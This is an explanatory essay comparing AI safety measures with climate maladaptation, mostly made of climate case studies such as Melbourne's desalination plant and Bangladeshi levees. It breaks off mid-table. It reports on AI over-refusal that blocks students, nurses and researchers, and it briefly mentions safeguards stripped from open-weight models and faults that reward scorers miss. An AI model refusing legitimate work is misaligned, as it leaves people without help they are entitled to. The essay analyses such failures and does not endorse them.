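# When AI Safety Measures Shift Risk Elsewhere: Lessons from Climate Maladaptation

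## What is maladaptation, and why compare AI safety with it?

Maladaptation is harm, or added vulnerability, that results from an action people took to reduce their vulnerability to climate change. The harm often falls on people other than those who acted. For example, farmers who divert more of a river to get through a dry season leave less water for the farms downstream. The upstream crops survive, so the diversion looks like a success to anyone who considers only the upstream farms.

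Steps to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company blocks its chatbot from answering detailed questions about viruses. The block may stop someone who wants to make a weapon, but it also stops students and medical researchers, and the would-be attacker may try another company's chatbot. Risk displacement occurs when reducing risk in one place raises it for other people, at other providers, at a later time or in another form. Climate researchers have spent about three decades defining and documenting it in their field, while AI safety has no settled vocabulary for it.

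### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Climate policy has two branches. Mitigation limits how much the climate changes, for example by burning less coal or planting forests that absorb carbon dioxide. Adaptation reduces the harm from the change that still happens, through measures such as flood walls or crops that need less water.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, explains climate risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability acting together. It defines these terms in *Annex I*, the glossary to the synthesis report of its sixth assessment. When heavy rain sends a river over its banks, for example, the flood is the hazard. The houses, shops and people on the low ground are exposed because the water can reach them, while the houses on the hill are not. Vulnerability is how readily each household comes to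 harm, given its sensitivity and its means of coping. A family with savings, insurance and an upper floor loses some carpets, while a pensioner in the basement flat next door may lose everything. Social rules can also make people more vulnerable. *Maladaptation: When adaptation to climate change goes very wrong* (Schipper, 2020) cites research from Bangladesh, where norms against women leaving home without a male relative trap women in their houses during floods.

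Moving houses uphill lowers exposure, while insurance lowers vulnerability. A seawall lowers exposure at first but can later raise it. *Addressing the risk of maladaptation to climate change* (Magnan, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) notes that a new seawall may attract more people to the land behind it because the land now seems safe. The IPCC defines residual risk as the risk that remains after mitigation and adaptation, and adds that adaptation can lower risk for some areas or populations while raising it for others.

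### Failure and maladaptation

*Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) defines maladaptation as action taken "ostensibly to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change" that harms, or raises the vulnerability of, "other systems, sectors or social groups". Later researchers most often start from this definition, which excludes adaptation that merely fails. If a town builds a wall and the first big flood pours over it, the town has wasted its money, but its people are roughly as vulnerable as before. If the wall protects the town but pushes the water into a village that used to stay dry, it is maladaptive.

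Barnett and O'Neill also listed five ways maladaptation can arise, from higher greenhouse gas emissions to commitments that narrow the choices of later generations. They judged each one "relative to alternatives", so a costly scheme is maladaptive only if it compares badly with something else the planners could have done.

Before climate researchers used the term "maladaptation", evolutionary biologists applied it to species that fit the environment of earlier generations better than the present one, according to Magnan and colleagues. In the climate literature, Barnett and O'Neill trace the term to a Canadian task force report that Smit edited in 1993 and to a 1997 article in which Burton called policies maladaptive if they increase vulnerability. In 1998, Scheraga and Grambsch counted an adaptation as maladaptive only if the damage it caused was as serious as the climate damage it avoided.

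The IPCC first defined maladaptation in 2001, and its glossary gave two definitions. The first is any change in natural or human systems that inadvertently increases vulnerability to the climate, which would include a badly sited housing estate whose builders never thought about the climate. The second is "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead", which covers only measures that people adopted as protection. Magnan and colleagues read the double definition as a sign of discomfort with the concept. The IPCC's next assessment hardly used the word, but the one after that gave it a whole section.

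The label "maladaptive" can also be wrong. Barnett and O'Neill cite Agrawal and Perrin's warning about herders who move their animals during drought. Detailed studies show that this migration is a routine and rational way to keep a livelihood going, though outsiders have often called it maladaptive. Observers who see the disruption but not what the herders would lose by staying will misjudge it.

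### Who has to be harmed?

Researchers have argued over the word "other" in Barnett and O'Neill's definition since it appeared. Read literally, the definition excludes measures that backfire on the people they were supposed to protect. Magnan and colleagues call this incomplete, pointing to many projects that reduced vulnerability in theory but raised it in practice for the same place or group. They prefer a 2016 definition by Juhola and colleagues, which includes increased vulnerability for the targeted people, for outsiders, or for both.

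Schipper, who co-wrote that review, later moved the emphasis to the intended beneficiaries. Schipper distinguishes "rebounding vulnerability", where the people a project was meant to help become more vulnerable, from "shifting vulnerability", where other people do. An example of rebounding is a programme that encourages farmers to sell their land and take jobs in an industry just as sensitive to the climate. When that industry sheds workers, they have no farms to return to. Schipper also describes side effects unrelated to climate vulnerability. In Peru, an adaptation project gave women small loans to start businesses, and domestic violence rose because men resented the women's success. Schipper would not call this maladaptation, serious as it is, because then every bad outcome would qualify. Hardly any project benefits everyone and harms nobody, but harm to the intended beneficiaries should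 be entirely preventable, and Schipper fears that a wide definition distracts planners from preventing it.

Schipper describes rebounding as the most accepted meaning of maladaptation. The current IPCC glossary has a wider definition that includes "increased or shifted vulnerability", more inequitable outcomes and diminished welfare, "now or in the future". The wider definition is more useful for AI. A chatbot's refusal to help a person in distress may rebound on that person, whereas blocking an attacker who then moves to a weaker service shifts the danger onto that service's users and victims. Schipper's warning still applies, though, because a customer who is annoyed has been inconvenienced, which is different from someone being put at greater risk.

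Schipper places adaptation and maladaptation on a continuum, as do Reckien and colleagues (2023). In Schipper's account, an action can move from one to the other as the climate, markets or habits change.

### What AI developers do to reduce harm

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. A safety measure is any step that reduces harm from such a system.

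The most familiar safety measure is refusal, where the model declines to answer or act on a request. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline or by rewarding it when it declines them. The model has to judge from the text alone, and a nurse asking about a lethal dose may write the same sentence as a poisoner. Declining a legitimate request is called over-refusal.

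A content filter is a separate system that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, and blocks or alters what it flags. A developer can tighten a filter overnight without changing the model. The filter has the same problem of judging intent, often with less of the conversation available.

Developers also limit release. They may keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and close accounts. Staged release widens access step by step. Under defender-first access, selected defenders get the model early to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The strictest option is to withhold a model altogether.

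Training penalties shape a model's behaviour before release. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained to stand in for human judgement. To discourage a fault such as flattery or cheating on a task, developers subtract points whenever the scorer detects it, so a fault that the scorer misses is not penalised.

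Open-weight models limit what all of these measures can achieve, because anyone can download their weights and the developer cannot recall them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that small teams with access to the weights can remove some safeguards cheaply. Private weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Openness allows outside scrutiny and makes power less concentrated in a few firms, but it also means that someone refused by one service may find another model that is an adequate substitute.

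### Mitigation and adaptation for AI

Bernardi and colleagues draw an explicit parallel with climate policy. They break the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. They call measures that act on development or spread "capability-modifying" and liken them to climate mitigation, because both tackle risk at its source. Measures that act on the later steps are adaptation, meant to reduce the damage from a capability once it has spread.

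The paper's running example is spear phishing, fraudulent email written for one particular recipient. A capability-modifying measure would be for a developer to train its model to refuse to write such messages. Adaptation starts from the assumption that criminals have a capable model anyway. A company can then make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train its staff to recognise the messages (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later blog post by one of the authors, puts the comparison more simply, saying that societies both cut emissions and build flood defences, and that they should do the equivalent for AI.

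Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why capability-modifying measures will not be enough. First, training gets cheaper, so more actors can build a given capability. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Second, safeguards fail because some developers leave them out and some users get round them. Third, the measures hinder beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, as when removing a model's knowledge of virology hampers people who fight diseases.

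Refusals, filters, staged release and safety training all count as mitigation in this framework, so calling them "maladaptive" is not strictly correct, because maladaptation is adaptation gone wrong. But climate researchers have already extended the term to mitigation. Schipper notes its use for mitigation projects that leave people worse off, such as a Cambodian forestry scheme that earned carbon credits by replacing natural forest with acacia plantations and kept residents from using the forest as they traditionally had.

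A better reason to accept the stretch is that a measure Bernardi and colleagues would classify as mitigation can displace risk as local adaptation does. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air reduces the hazard everywhere, whereas one chatbot's refusal reduces it only to the extent that the person asking has no substitute. Where a substitute exists, the capability is already available elsewhere, and the refusal works more like a flood wall on one part of a riverbank, which protects the land behind it but can send the water somewhere else.

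### Has anyone made this comparison before?

Several authors have made similar arguments. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI regulation, Paz (2025) argues that rules which sort AI systems into risk categories tend to displace harm instead of removing it. In Paz's account, firms redesign their products around the categories, which moves risk from regulated fields to unregulated ones and from visible companies to obscure ones. Paz calls this failure predictable, but supports the claim with general properties of complex systems and offers no measurements. Paz also focuses on government regulation, and so says little about what happens when a developer adds a filter.

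*Alignment Backfire* (2026) measured harmful behaviour in simulated groups of language-model agents working in 16 languages. In Japanese, a composite index of harmful group behaviour was about 0.77 standard deviations higher when every agent was instructed to behave safely than when none was. In some other languages the index fell. The study takes its concepts from medicine and psychology: iatrogenesis (harm caused by a treatment) and risk homeostasis (the idea that people who feel safer take more risks).

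Two other works use climate policy as a source of advice on governing AI, though neither studies maladaptation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends adaptive management, in which regulators revise rules as evidence comes in. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on the American energy sector's experience of rapid technological change.

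No published work appears to have applied the climate typology of maladaptation to AI safety measures, although a search could have missed one. Applying it here is therefore a proposal, and there are reasons to doubt that it fits. Bernardi and colleagues observe that AI's part in causing harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the mechanisms behind climate change. Also, attackers, customers and rival companies watch a safety measure and choose how to respond, whereas floodwater just runs downhill. They may go elsewhere in large numbers or give up at the first obstacle, and no one can tell which from climate cases.

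## What kinds of maladaptation have climate researchers identified?

Barnett and O'Neill listed five ways a protective measure can do harm. It can raise greenhouse gas emissions, burden the most vulnerable, cost more than the alternatives, weaken people's incentives to adapt, or commit later generations to one course. Later researchers sorted the same harms by who suffers them or by how they change people's existing vulnerability. Barnett and O'Neill illustrated all five types with Melbourne's water supply, and the city's experience since then provides a test of their judgement.

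### Five types in one city

Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, was short of water when Barnett and O'Neill wrote in 2009. Its rainfall had been below the long-term average every year since late 1996, and its reservoirs had averaged less than 30% full since March 2008. In 2007 the state's Premier had declared a water crisis and announced two projects. A desalination plant at Wonthaggi would produce up to 150 billion litres of drinking water a year from seawater, and the Sugarloaf Pipeline would bring another 75 billion litres a year from an irrigation scheme in the north of the state. Barnett and O'Neill judged that the two projects showed all five types of maladaptation.

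Some measures that protect people from the effects of climate change also add to it. Air conditioning is the usual example. It keeps people safe in a heatwave but uses a lot of energy, and the emissions make further adaptation necessary later. Desalination has the same drawback. Running the Wonthaggi plant would produce greenhouse gases equivalent to over 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to a 2008 inquiry for the state's planning minister that Barnett and O'Neill cite. Supporters answered that the plant would be carbon neutral because new renewable energy capacity would match its demand. Barnett and O'Neill replied that this new capacity would equal 70 to 90% of existing renewable capacity, and that without the plant it could have reduced the state's existing emissions. Their reply holds only if someone would have paid for the new capacity even without the plant.

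The second type of maladaptation disproportionately burdens the most vulnerable. The two projects would cost at least AU$4.25 billion, which water users would repay through estimated price rises of 11% a year between 2009 and 2013, or about 52% over the four years. These rises hurt poorer households more because they spend a larger share of their income on water and have fewer ways to use less. Tenants, for example, usually cannot install a rainwater tank. The plant would also occupy thirteen sites significant to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who strongly opposed it.

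An opportunity cost is what people give up by choosing one option over another. The pipeline would reduce the flow of the Murray River, which was already critically short of water, and the plant would harm life on the nearby seabed. Barnett and O'Neill argued that Melbourne could have avoided most of this by treating wastewater to the highest standard and pumping it into the reservoirs. This would supply roughly 320 GL a year instead of 225, or 42% more water than the two projects combined, at 60% of the cost. The comparison is rough because the recycling figures come from a 2003 government paper, published four years before the Premier announced the projects. They also recommended rainwater tanks for gardens and toilets, relying on a consultants' study for conservation groups, but claimed a saving only for houses with large roofs.

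Many households had already adapted to the drought by taking shorter showers, reusing water from washing, collecting rain and replacing garden plants that needed a lot of water with native ones. The state had encouraged this cheaply, with public education and rebates on tanks. Barnett and O'Neill predicted that the projects would undo some of this adaptation by making water the government's responsibility, since people have less reason to save water when they know a large desalination plant can make more. They offered no measurements to support the prediction.

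Path dependency means that a decision made now narrows the choices available later. A city that has spent billions on a desalination plant has debts, contracts and staff tied to it, and will find it hard to change course if the climate or the economy changes unexpectedly. Barnett and O'Neill cited Santa Barbara, California, as a warning. The city built a US$34 million desalination plant in 1990 and, by their account in 2009, had never used it because enough rain fell. The city described the plant as an insurance policy, but Barnett and O'Neill suspected that it kept the plant mainly because it had already paid for it.

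### How much has Melbourne used the plant?

For several years the Wonthaggi desalination plant looked like a repeat of Santa Barbara's. It produced 23.9 GL during testing in 2012, after the drought had ended, and then no more water until the 2016–17 financial year.

Since then Melbourne has used it often. The Victorian Government puts total deliveries from 2016–17 to June 2026 at 505 GL. The largest deliveries came after the government ordered 125 GL a year for three years from 2019–20, according to Pump Industry (2026), a trade publication. SBS's *Desal tops up Melbourne water storages* reported that the reservoirs were 49.8% full when water from the first of those orders began to flow. Demand for the plant's water then fell again, and the local Sentinel-Times' *Big dry prompts desalination plant order* described an order for 50 GL in April 2025 as the first since March 2022. That order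 followed the biggest annual fall in the city's reserves since the peak of the drought, from 90.7% to 78.1%, according to the Victorian Government's *Desalinated water to boost storages*.

In April 2026 the government ordered 150 GL, its largest order ever and the plant's full annual capacity. The reservoirs had fallen to 67.1% full, and Melbourne Water's *Desalinated water to continue to boost storages* (2026) put the chance of water restrictions the following summer at 20 to 49%. Deliveries began a month early, on 1 June. By 1 September, after a fairly wet winter, the reservoirs were 69.3% full, lower than a year before, according to Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026).

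Over the ten financial years to June 2026, the plant delivered an average of about 50 GL a year, roughly a third of what it could have produced. That is a modest return on an expensive plant, but it roughly matches the city's shortfall. Melbourne Water, the utility that manages the city's reservoirs, says Melbourne now uses 50 to 70 GL a year more than flows naturally into them. In a drought the reservoirs can also drop by as much as 20% in one year, more than the plant can replace. The Victorian Government's *Desalination water order* (2026) gives this as the reason for ordering water before the reservoirs run low. The government and the utility have an interest in defending the plant, but the deliveries show that Santa Barbara's experience was a poor guide to Melbourne's.

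This only partly vindicates the plant. It needs more energy the more it runs, so regular use does not answer the complaint about emissions. Regular use also does not show that desalination was the best choice, because recycled wastewater might have filled the same gap for less money. Barnett and O'Neill feared that Melbourne might close off that option, but a 2025 water plan considers recycled water and stormwater alongside more desalination. Delivery figures do not measure whether households became more careless with water, and they have no bearing on the pipeline. Barnett and O'Neill had good reason to say that the projects burdened other people, but they underestimated how much the city would need the water.

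Tubi and Williams (2020), in *Beyond binary outcomes in climate adaptation*, use the case of desalination to argue that researchers should record the adaptive and maladaptive effects of each measure together, including where and when each effect occurs, instead of classifying measures as successes or failures. Under this approach, researchers would record both that the Wonthaggi desalination plant made Melbourne less dependent on rain and that it raised the city's energy use and water bills.

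### Three outcomes, by who suffers them

In 2016 Juhola and colleagues classified maladaptation into three outcomes, based on where the harm ends up. The first two are rebounding and shifting vulnerability. Schipper draws the same distinction, but Juhola and colleagues also count harm to whoever took the measure, such as a farmer, as rebounding. The third is eroded sustainable development, where a measure damages something that many people share, such as clean water or a stable climate.

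Neset, Wiréhn and colleagues, including Juhola, later applied the scheme to farming in *Maladaptation in Nordic agriculture*. They reviewed 60 publications and interviewed 23 farmers, officials and advisers in Sweden and Finland. The harm they found most often was a rebound, in which adapting costs the farm money for drainage, irrigation, fertiliser or pesticides. A single decision can also have several effects. A farmer who grows maize because summers are longer may need more fertiliser and pesticide, which reduces the farm's income and can pollute water that other people use.

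Most of these were possible harms that people described, since many of the measures were new or still being planned. Whether a measure counts as maladaptive can also depend on how long researchers wait before judging its cost. A new drainage system is a financial burden in the year the farmer buys it but may have paid for itself ten years later.

How an outcome is classified under Juhola's scheme also depends on how one defines the group that a measure should protect. In Melbourne, the lower flow in the Murray River is a shift, and the plant's emissions erode a shared resource. The price rise is harder to classify. It is a rebound if the plant is meant to benefit the whole city, but if poor households pay for security that mainly benefits people with large gardens, the burden has shifted from one group of residents to another. Planners who consider only the city as a whole will miss this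 shift between residents.

### Three processes, by what happens to existing vulnerability

After Norway's development minister asked how climate adaptation aid affects vulnerability in poorer countries, Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues reviewed 34 case studies of aid projects. *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (2021) describes the three processes they found.

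Some projects reinforce existing vulnerability, usually because local elites capture the benefits. A farming project in São Tomé and Príncipe offered help only to landowners, although landless people had less secure livelihoods. Other projects redistribute vulnerability, as when flood embankments shift risk to communities downstream. Still others create new vulnerability, often by solving a short-term problem in a way that causes a larger one later. For example, dykes and seawalls can attract people to dangerous land, an effect known as the safe development paradox.

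The review shows that these kinds of maladaptation occur, but not how often. The team started with projects its members already knew, then found others by searching for keywords and following references. Projects that succeeded without attracting attention would be less likely to turn up.

### Where the schemes agree

The three schemes were not designed to fit together, and one project can fall into several categories within each. Their categories can still be roughly matched by the harm they describe.

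| Harm | Five types (2010) | Three outcomes (2016) | Three processes (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people outside the project | Burdening the most vulnerable | Shifting vulnerability | Redistributing vulnerability |
| To the people it was meant to help | Weaker incentives to adapt | Rebounding vulnerability | Reinforcing or creating vulnerability |
| To shared resources | Higher emissions | Eroded sustainable development | No separate category |
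| To people's choices later | Path dependency | Rebounding vulnerability, after a delay | Creating vulnerability |
| From passing over a better option | High opportunity cost | No separate category | No separate category |

In all three schemes, protecting one group can harm another, and the harm may come years later. Barnett and O'Neill agree with Eriksen and colleagues about who is usually harmed. In the cases that Eriksen's team reviewed, the added vulnerability tended to follow existing divisions of gender, race, age, disability and class, so that people with the least political power ended up worse off. Reckien and colleagues later combined two of the ideas in one definition, which covers responses that worsen or shift vulnerability or exposure as well as those that erode sustainable development.

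Of the kinds of maladaptation Barnett and O'Neill list, opportunity cost fits their definition least well. They distinguish maladaptation from measures that merely fail, yet they include measures whose only fault is being too expensive. One way to reconcile the two is to ask how the money would otherwise have been spent. An expensive plan is maladaptive if a cheaper one would have left enough to protect a second town, because that town is now more vulnerable than it needed to be. The plan is wasteful but not maladaptive if the savings would have gone to a new stadium.

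People outside research also worry about opportunity cost. *Redefining climate change maladaptation using a values-based approach in forests* reports on 16 focus groups in British Columbia, Canada, that discussed using genetic data to choose trees suited to the expected future climate of the planting area. The possible sources of maladaptation that emerged included opportunity cost, path dependence, too narrow an idea of what adaptation is for, and technical failure, which Barnett and O'Neill would exclude.

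### Who decides what counts, and when?

Critics of the concept point out that whether a measure is called maladaptive depends on who is judging it. Barnett and O'Neill accept that people in one place may call a measure a success while people elsewhere, or later, call it a failure. A Melbourne official responsible for preventing water shortages and a Bunurong elder would have judged the Wonthaggi plant differently even if they had agreed on all the facts.

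The date of the assessment matters as much. In 2008, with the reservoirs below 30%, the plant looked like a necessity. In 2015 it looked like a costly mistake, and in 2026 the state ordered all the water it could make. The verdict can reverse even if the plant's design stays the same. Magnan and colleagues list as an unsettled question whether a decision was maladaptive if its harm appears only after many years. It seems fairer to judge the decision by what planners could have known at the time, and to judge the outcome separately by what happened.

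Maladaptation is also hard to measure. Juhola and Käyhkö (2023), in *Maladaptation as a concept and a metric in national adaptation policy*, observe that governments often mention maladaptation in their national plans, although nobody has agreed on a definition or a way to measure when such a plan goes wrong. *The Politics of Maladaptation* adds that effects arrive late, data are missing, and governments keep changing their policies while researchers try to assess them.

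The IPCC partly accepted this point in its 2022 report, which, like Schipper and Reckien, placed adaptation and maladaptation on a continuum. Carbon Brief's *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* explains the change as a recognition that no action is good or bad in itself. The result depends on local circumstances, how people plan and carry out the action, and what they choose to measure. Using a continuum still requires someone to judge whose vulnerability rose, compared with what alternative, and by what date. An accusation of maladaptation that doesn't specify these is hard to check.

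Outsiders have wrongly called herders' migration maladaptive, and such careless use of the label matters. Ethiopia has recently forced herders in its outlying lowlands to settle, as part of a national strategy for climate resilience. Eriksen and colleagues report that settlement programmes there have left herders with less secure food supplies and more vulnerable than before. They do not trace the policy to the academic label, but the misunderstanding of why herders move that makes migration look maladaptive would also make settlement look helpful. Comparing migration with the alternatives, as Barnett and O'Neill themselves propose, would reveal the error, so it does not discredit the concept.

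### Were the harms unexpected?

Most definitions describe maladaptation as unintended. In *Beyond unintentionality*, Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025) argue that this understates planners' responsibility. They note that researchers have documented maladaptation around the world and in many sectors, and that it tends to hurt people whom governments and companies have treated badly for generations. They conclude that when the same kind of harm keeps reaching the same kinds of people, one should expect it.

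They also offer reasons why researchers keep calling maladaptation accidental. Adaptation is by definition an attempt to reduce harm, so any harm it causes looks like a side effect. Researchers who study complex systems are trained to expect surprises, and may be surprised by results they could have predicted by looking at money and power. In parts of India, for example, drip irrigation was supposed to save groundwater but did not reduce its use, and in some cases increased it. Shah and colleagues suggest that farmers may have adopted the equipment so they could farm more land.

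Shah and colleagues dispute the view, held by Schipper, that bad planning is the primary cause of maladaptation. They accept that better planning, including better consultation and assessments, helps, but believe the harm will recur for as long as colonial, racial and capitalist systems shape who has land, money and a say in decisions. In the Peruvian Andes, they report, the state blamed herders' grazing for damage to mountain wetlands, and its conservation measures put Quechua people under renewed pressure to leave their land.

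Some climate researchers want their colleagues to stop arguing about whether planners intend harm, and they do not accuse planners of it themselves. One reason is that American communities with evidence that pollution fell disproportionately on them often lost in court because they could not prove that anyone had discriminated on purpose.

*The Politics of Maladaptation* classifies "unintended" harms by who knew about them beforehand. Sometimes everyone knows that a harm is likely and the project goes ahead anyway. In other cases, outsiders know but the planners do not, the planners know and hide it, or nobody knows. The Melbourne plant belongs largely in the first group. Before it produced any water, an official inquiry had published its expected emissions, the utility had published its planned price rises, and the Bunurong had made their opposition plain. Shah and colleagues are right that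 harm like this should surprise nobody. One can agree without accepting their account of colonialism and capitalism, because the government's own documents were enough to foresee the harm.

Their stronger claim, that maladaptation may be inevitable under unjust systems, has less support. They illustrate it with cases in which harm occurred, which cannot show how many projects in the same societies avoided harm. It is also easier to foresee that a large programme will cause some harm than to predict which village will suffer it. Schipper considers maladaptation difficult to identify with certainty in advance, and the argument about recurring patterns does not remove that difficulty.

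In *Is adaptation reducing vulnerability or redistributing it?*, Atteridge and Remling (2017) examined how policymakers, project planners and international funds treat the possibility that adaptation moves risk from one group to another. Some of them mentioned this possibility, but it had little influence on which projects they chose or how they evaluated the results. Researchers had written a good deal about the concept but had gathered little evidence on who gained and who lost from real projects.

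## What happened when climate protection shifted risk?

Field studies show in detail how a project that protects some people can leave others worse off. Most of these studies are descriptive, and few include a comparison group or measurements from before the project began. Magnan and colleagues drew their four cases, in the Maldives, Ethiopia, South Africa and Bangladesh, from 12 projects discussed at a workshop. Participants had chosen most of the 12 as representative of maladaptation, so the cases cannot show how often such harm occurs.

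### Vietnam's dams and forest rules

Heavy rain in Vietnam's mountains can flood the lowlands. The government's dam-building and forest protection may reduce this flooding, because hydroelectric dams can hold back some of the water and forests can slow it. Eriksen and colleagues, drawing on research by Malin Beckman, report that these policies also cut off mountain people, who already had little political influence, from land and forest they relied on.

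A household that can plant another field or gather food and firewood in the forest has something to fall back on when a storm destroys its crop. If the government closes the forest, a storm of the same strength does the household more harm. The family loses access immediately but may not feel the full effect until its next bad harvest.

For *Upland development, climate-related risk and institutional conditions for adaptation in Vietnam*, Beckman and Nguyen (2016) interviewed villagers and local officials in two upland districts, where floods, storms and drought often caused losses. They argue that Vietnam's policy of dividing the uplands into protected forest and land for intensive farming or tree plantations makes livelihoods riskier and harms the environment. Many villagers and local leaders wanted better irrigation and access to land and forest. But Beckman (2017) reports in a policy brief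 that even organisations that campaign for forest people tend to ask only for the right to manage forests for protection.

The brief also cites a study of the forested uplands of the Greater Mekong region, which found that 75% of the population lived below national poverty lines and lacked the resources to be sure of having enough food. Mountain areas are often poor for other reasons, so this figure cannot show that forest protection caused the poverty. The interviews are better evidence because they record what people lost and why it mattered to them. Whether Vietnam benefited overall depends on how much flood damage the lowlands avoided. The dams also generate electricity, so flood protection is not the only reason upland people lost land to them.

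### Sandbags on a Cape Town beach

Leisure Bay is a residential complex on the shore at Milnerton, Cape Town. Each winter, storms cut further into the bank between its gardens and the beach. In the early 2000s, according to Magnan and colleagues, the owners' association paid for sandbags along the bank. Ultraviolet light broke the bags apart, and they shed strands of plastic. Joubert (2016), in *Planning for climate responses' unintended fallout*, adds that the collapsed bags made the beach smaller and cut off access to it. Tourism revenue fell across the bay, and the owners' own property lost value as the beach became less attractive.

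Harm to the beach and its visitors is a shift in vulnerability or welfare from one place to another, while the fall in property prices is a rebound. Neither account gives figures for the lost tourism or the fall in prices. The barrier's date is also uncertain. Athina May reports in the local newspaper Tabletalk that the same association put up a sandbag barrier in 2013, and that the city condemned it for breaking regulations, including through illegal sand mining on the beachfront. Either the owners built two barriers or one of the dates is wrong.

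The beach was probably shrinking even without the sandbags. Waves carry sand away in winter and return it in summer, but urban development has reduced the amount that returns, according to the City of Cape Town's *City explains recent coastal erosion along Cape Town's Atlantic Coastline* (2023). The City describes the whole stretch from Lagoon Beach, where Leisure Bay stands, to Sunset Beach as slowly eroding. The sandbags may therefore have caused only part of the loss of beach, though they clearly caused the plastic litter.

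The owners later put up a fence to protect the dunes, and the national environment department said the fence illegally kept the public off a public beach. The owners' consultant replied that the fence stood on their land and that nothing else would protect the dunes. The city would not act until it had settled the official high-water mark, which would determine whose land the fence was on. No one was clearly responsible for weighing the owners' gardens against the public's use of the beach.

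Similar harm occurred in Nepal after farmers responded to a drought in 2010 by digging ponds in a dry riverbed and pumping groundwater to their fields. Magnan and colleagues report that when the rains returned, the river ran differently through the altered bed and flooded large areas that had not flooded before.

### "Palliative adaptation" in Bangladesh

Some harms take decades to appear, so researchers must judge a project before they can observe its harms. The Coastal Climate-Resilient Infrastructure Project in south-west Bangladesh is an example. The Bangladeshi government, the Asian Development Bank and two other international funders committed USD 160 million to it. They planned to upgrade about 540 km of roads, bridges and culverts, improve local markets, and build or repair cyclone shelters for people and animals. One of the funders expected the project to benefit about 3.5 million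 people in 12 districts.

Magnan and colleagues accept that the project makes sense in the short term. They worry that if it succeeds, people who would otherwise have left this coast will stay, and others may move there as the economy improves. They consider it almost certain that the rising sea will permanently affect large parts of the project area, however well engineers build the roads. The Asian Development Bank has warned that extreme weather and rising seas could displace some 35 million people from the coastal districts by 2050. Magnan and colleagues call the project "palliative adaptation", meaning that it improves conditions for a time before they get worse.

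In 2016, Magnan and colleagues forecast that the project "may insidiously encourage" people to remain. Five years later, Eriksen and colleagues cited their paper as evidence that the project had "served to encourage people to remain". Neither paper reports how many people stayed, left or arrived because of the project, so the later wording makes a prediction sound like an observation.

The project could be worthwhile even if the forecast proves right. Cyclone shelters can save lives in the decades before the sea advances, and a family that earns more because of a better road can more easily afford to move. Whether staying was a mistake also depends on where people could have gone instead.

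### The safe development paradox

The fear about the Bangladeshi coast is an example of the safe development paradox, in which protection attracts people to dangerous land. When the protection is a levee, an embankment that keeps water off low ground, researchers often call this the levee effect. The effect can occur without anyone moving. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (2019) defines it as owners investing more in their property because a levee protects it, which increases the damage if the levee breaks. People who feel safe may also prepare less for a flood.

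The effect on risk depends on how much development the levee attracts. Suppose a river floods a town once every ten years on average and does $10 million of damage each time, an average loss of $1 million a year. A levee that holds back all but a once-in-a-century flood would cut this to $100,000 a year if nothing else changed. If people then built so much behind the levee that a flood would do $50 million of damage, the average loss would be $500,000 a year. That is half the original loss, but each flood would do five times as much damage. The average loss would exceed the original $1 million only if the damage from each flood grew more than tenfold.

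In *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (2007), Kates, Colten and colleagues describe this as a long-term pattern in which societies suffer less from frequent hazards but become more vulnerable to rare, very large ones. They compare it to putting out forest fires quickly, which lets fuel build up for the fire that eventually escapes. William Travis, a geographer interviewed for Discover's *When Climate Adaptation Backfires* (2023), goes further, saying losses can end up higher than if nobody had built the protection. That is possible, but a single catastrophe behind a levee does not prove it, because the smaller floods that the levee kept out must also be counted.

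*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that many people moved onto protected land in Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, after the authorities built new levees there in 1964. In November 1970 a cyclone drove water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. It is unclear how many of them would have lived somewhere equally dangerous if the levees had not been built.

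Japan's sea walls may have made people less ready to flee the 2011 tsunami. In an interview in Scientific American, *Climate Adaptation Can Backfire If We Aren't Careful*, the journalist Stephen Robert Miller describes research on coastal towns that had recently invested in walls and had no recent memory of a tsunami. More people died in those towns, and people behind the walls took slightly longer to evacuate. The researchers attributed both results largely to a false sense of security.

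### Did more people die behind the Jamuna levees?

A widely repeated claim about deaths also comes from Bangladesh. Carbon Brief's *Why avoiding climate change 'maladaptation' is vital* (2021), a guest article about the review by Eriksen and colleagues, mentions evidence that mortality rates have "actually increased" because of flood protection along the Jamuna River. This claim is based on the study by Ferdous and colleagues, but the study's findings are more modest.

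In the 1960s the authorities built a long levee on the west bank of the Jamuna, which they maintained reliably only in some places, and none on the east bank. Ferdous and colleagues used this difference to compare two rural areas, one with a levee and one without, and two towns on the west bank, Sirajganj and Gaibandha. Engineers had raised and strengthened the levee at Sirajganj in the 1990s, while Gaibandha had weaker protection. After the river reached a record height in August 2017, the researchers compared government figures for flood deaths in the four areas. The last column of the table shows each area's death rate multiplied by its population in the 2011 census.

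| Area | Levee protection | Population | Flood deaths per 100,000 people | Approximate number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Gaibandha | Protected | 111,000 | 3 | 3 |
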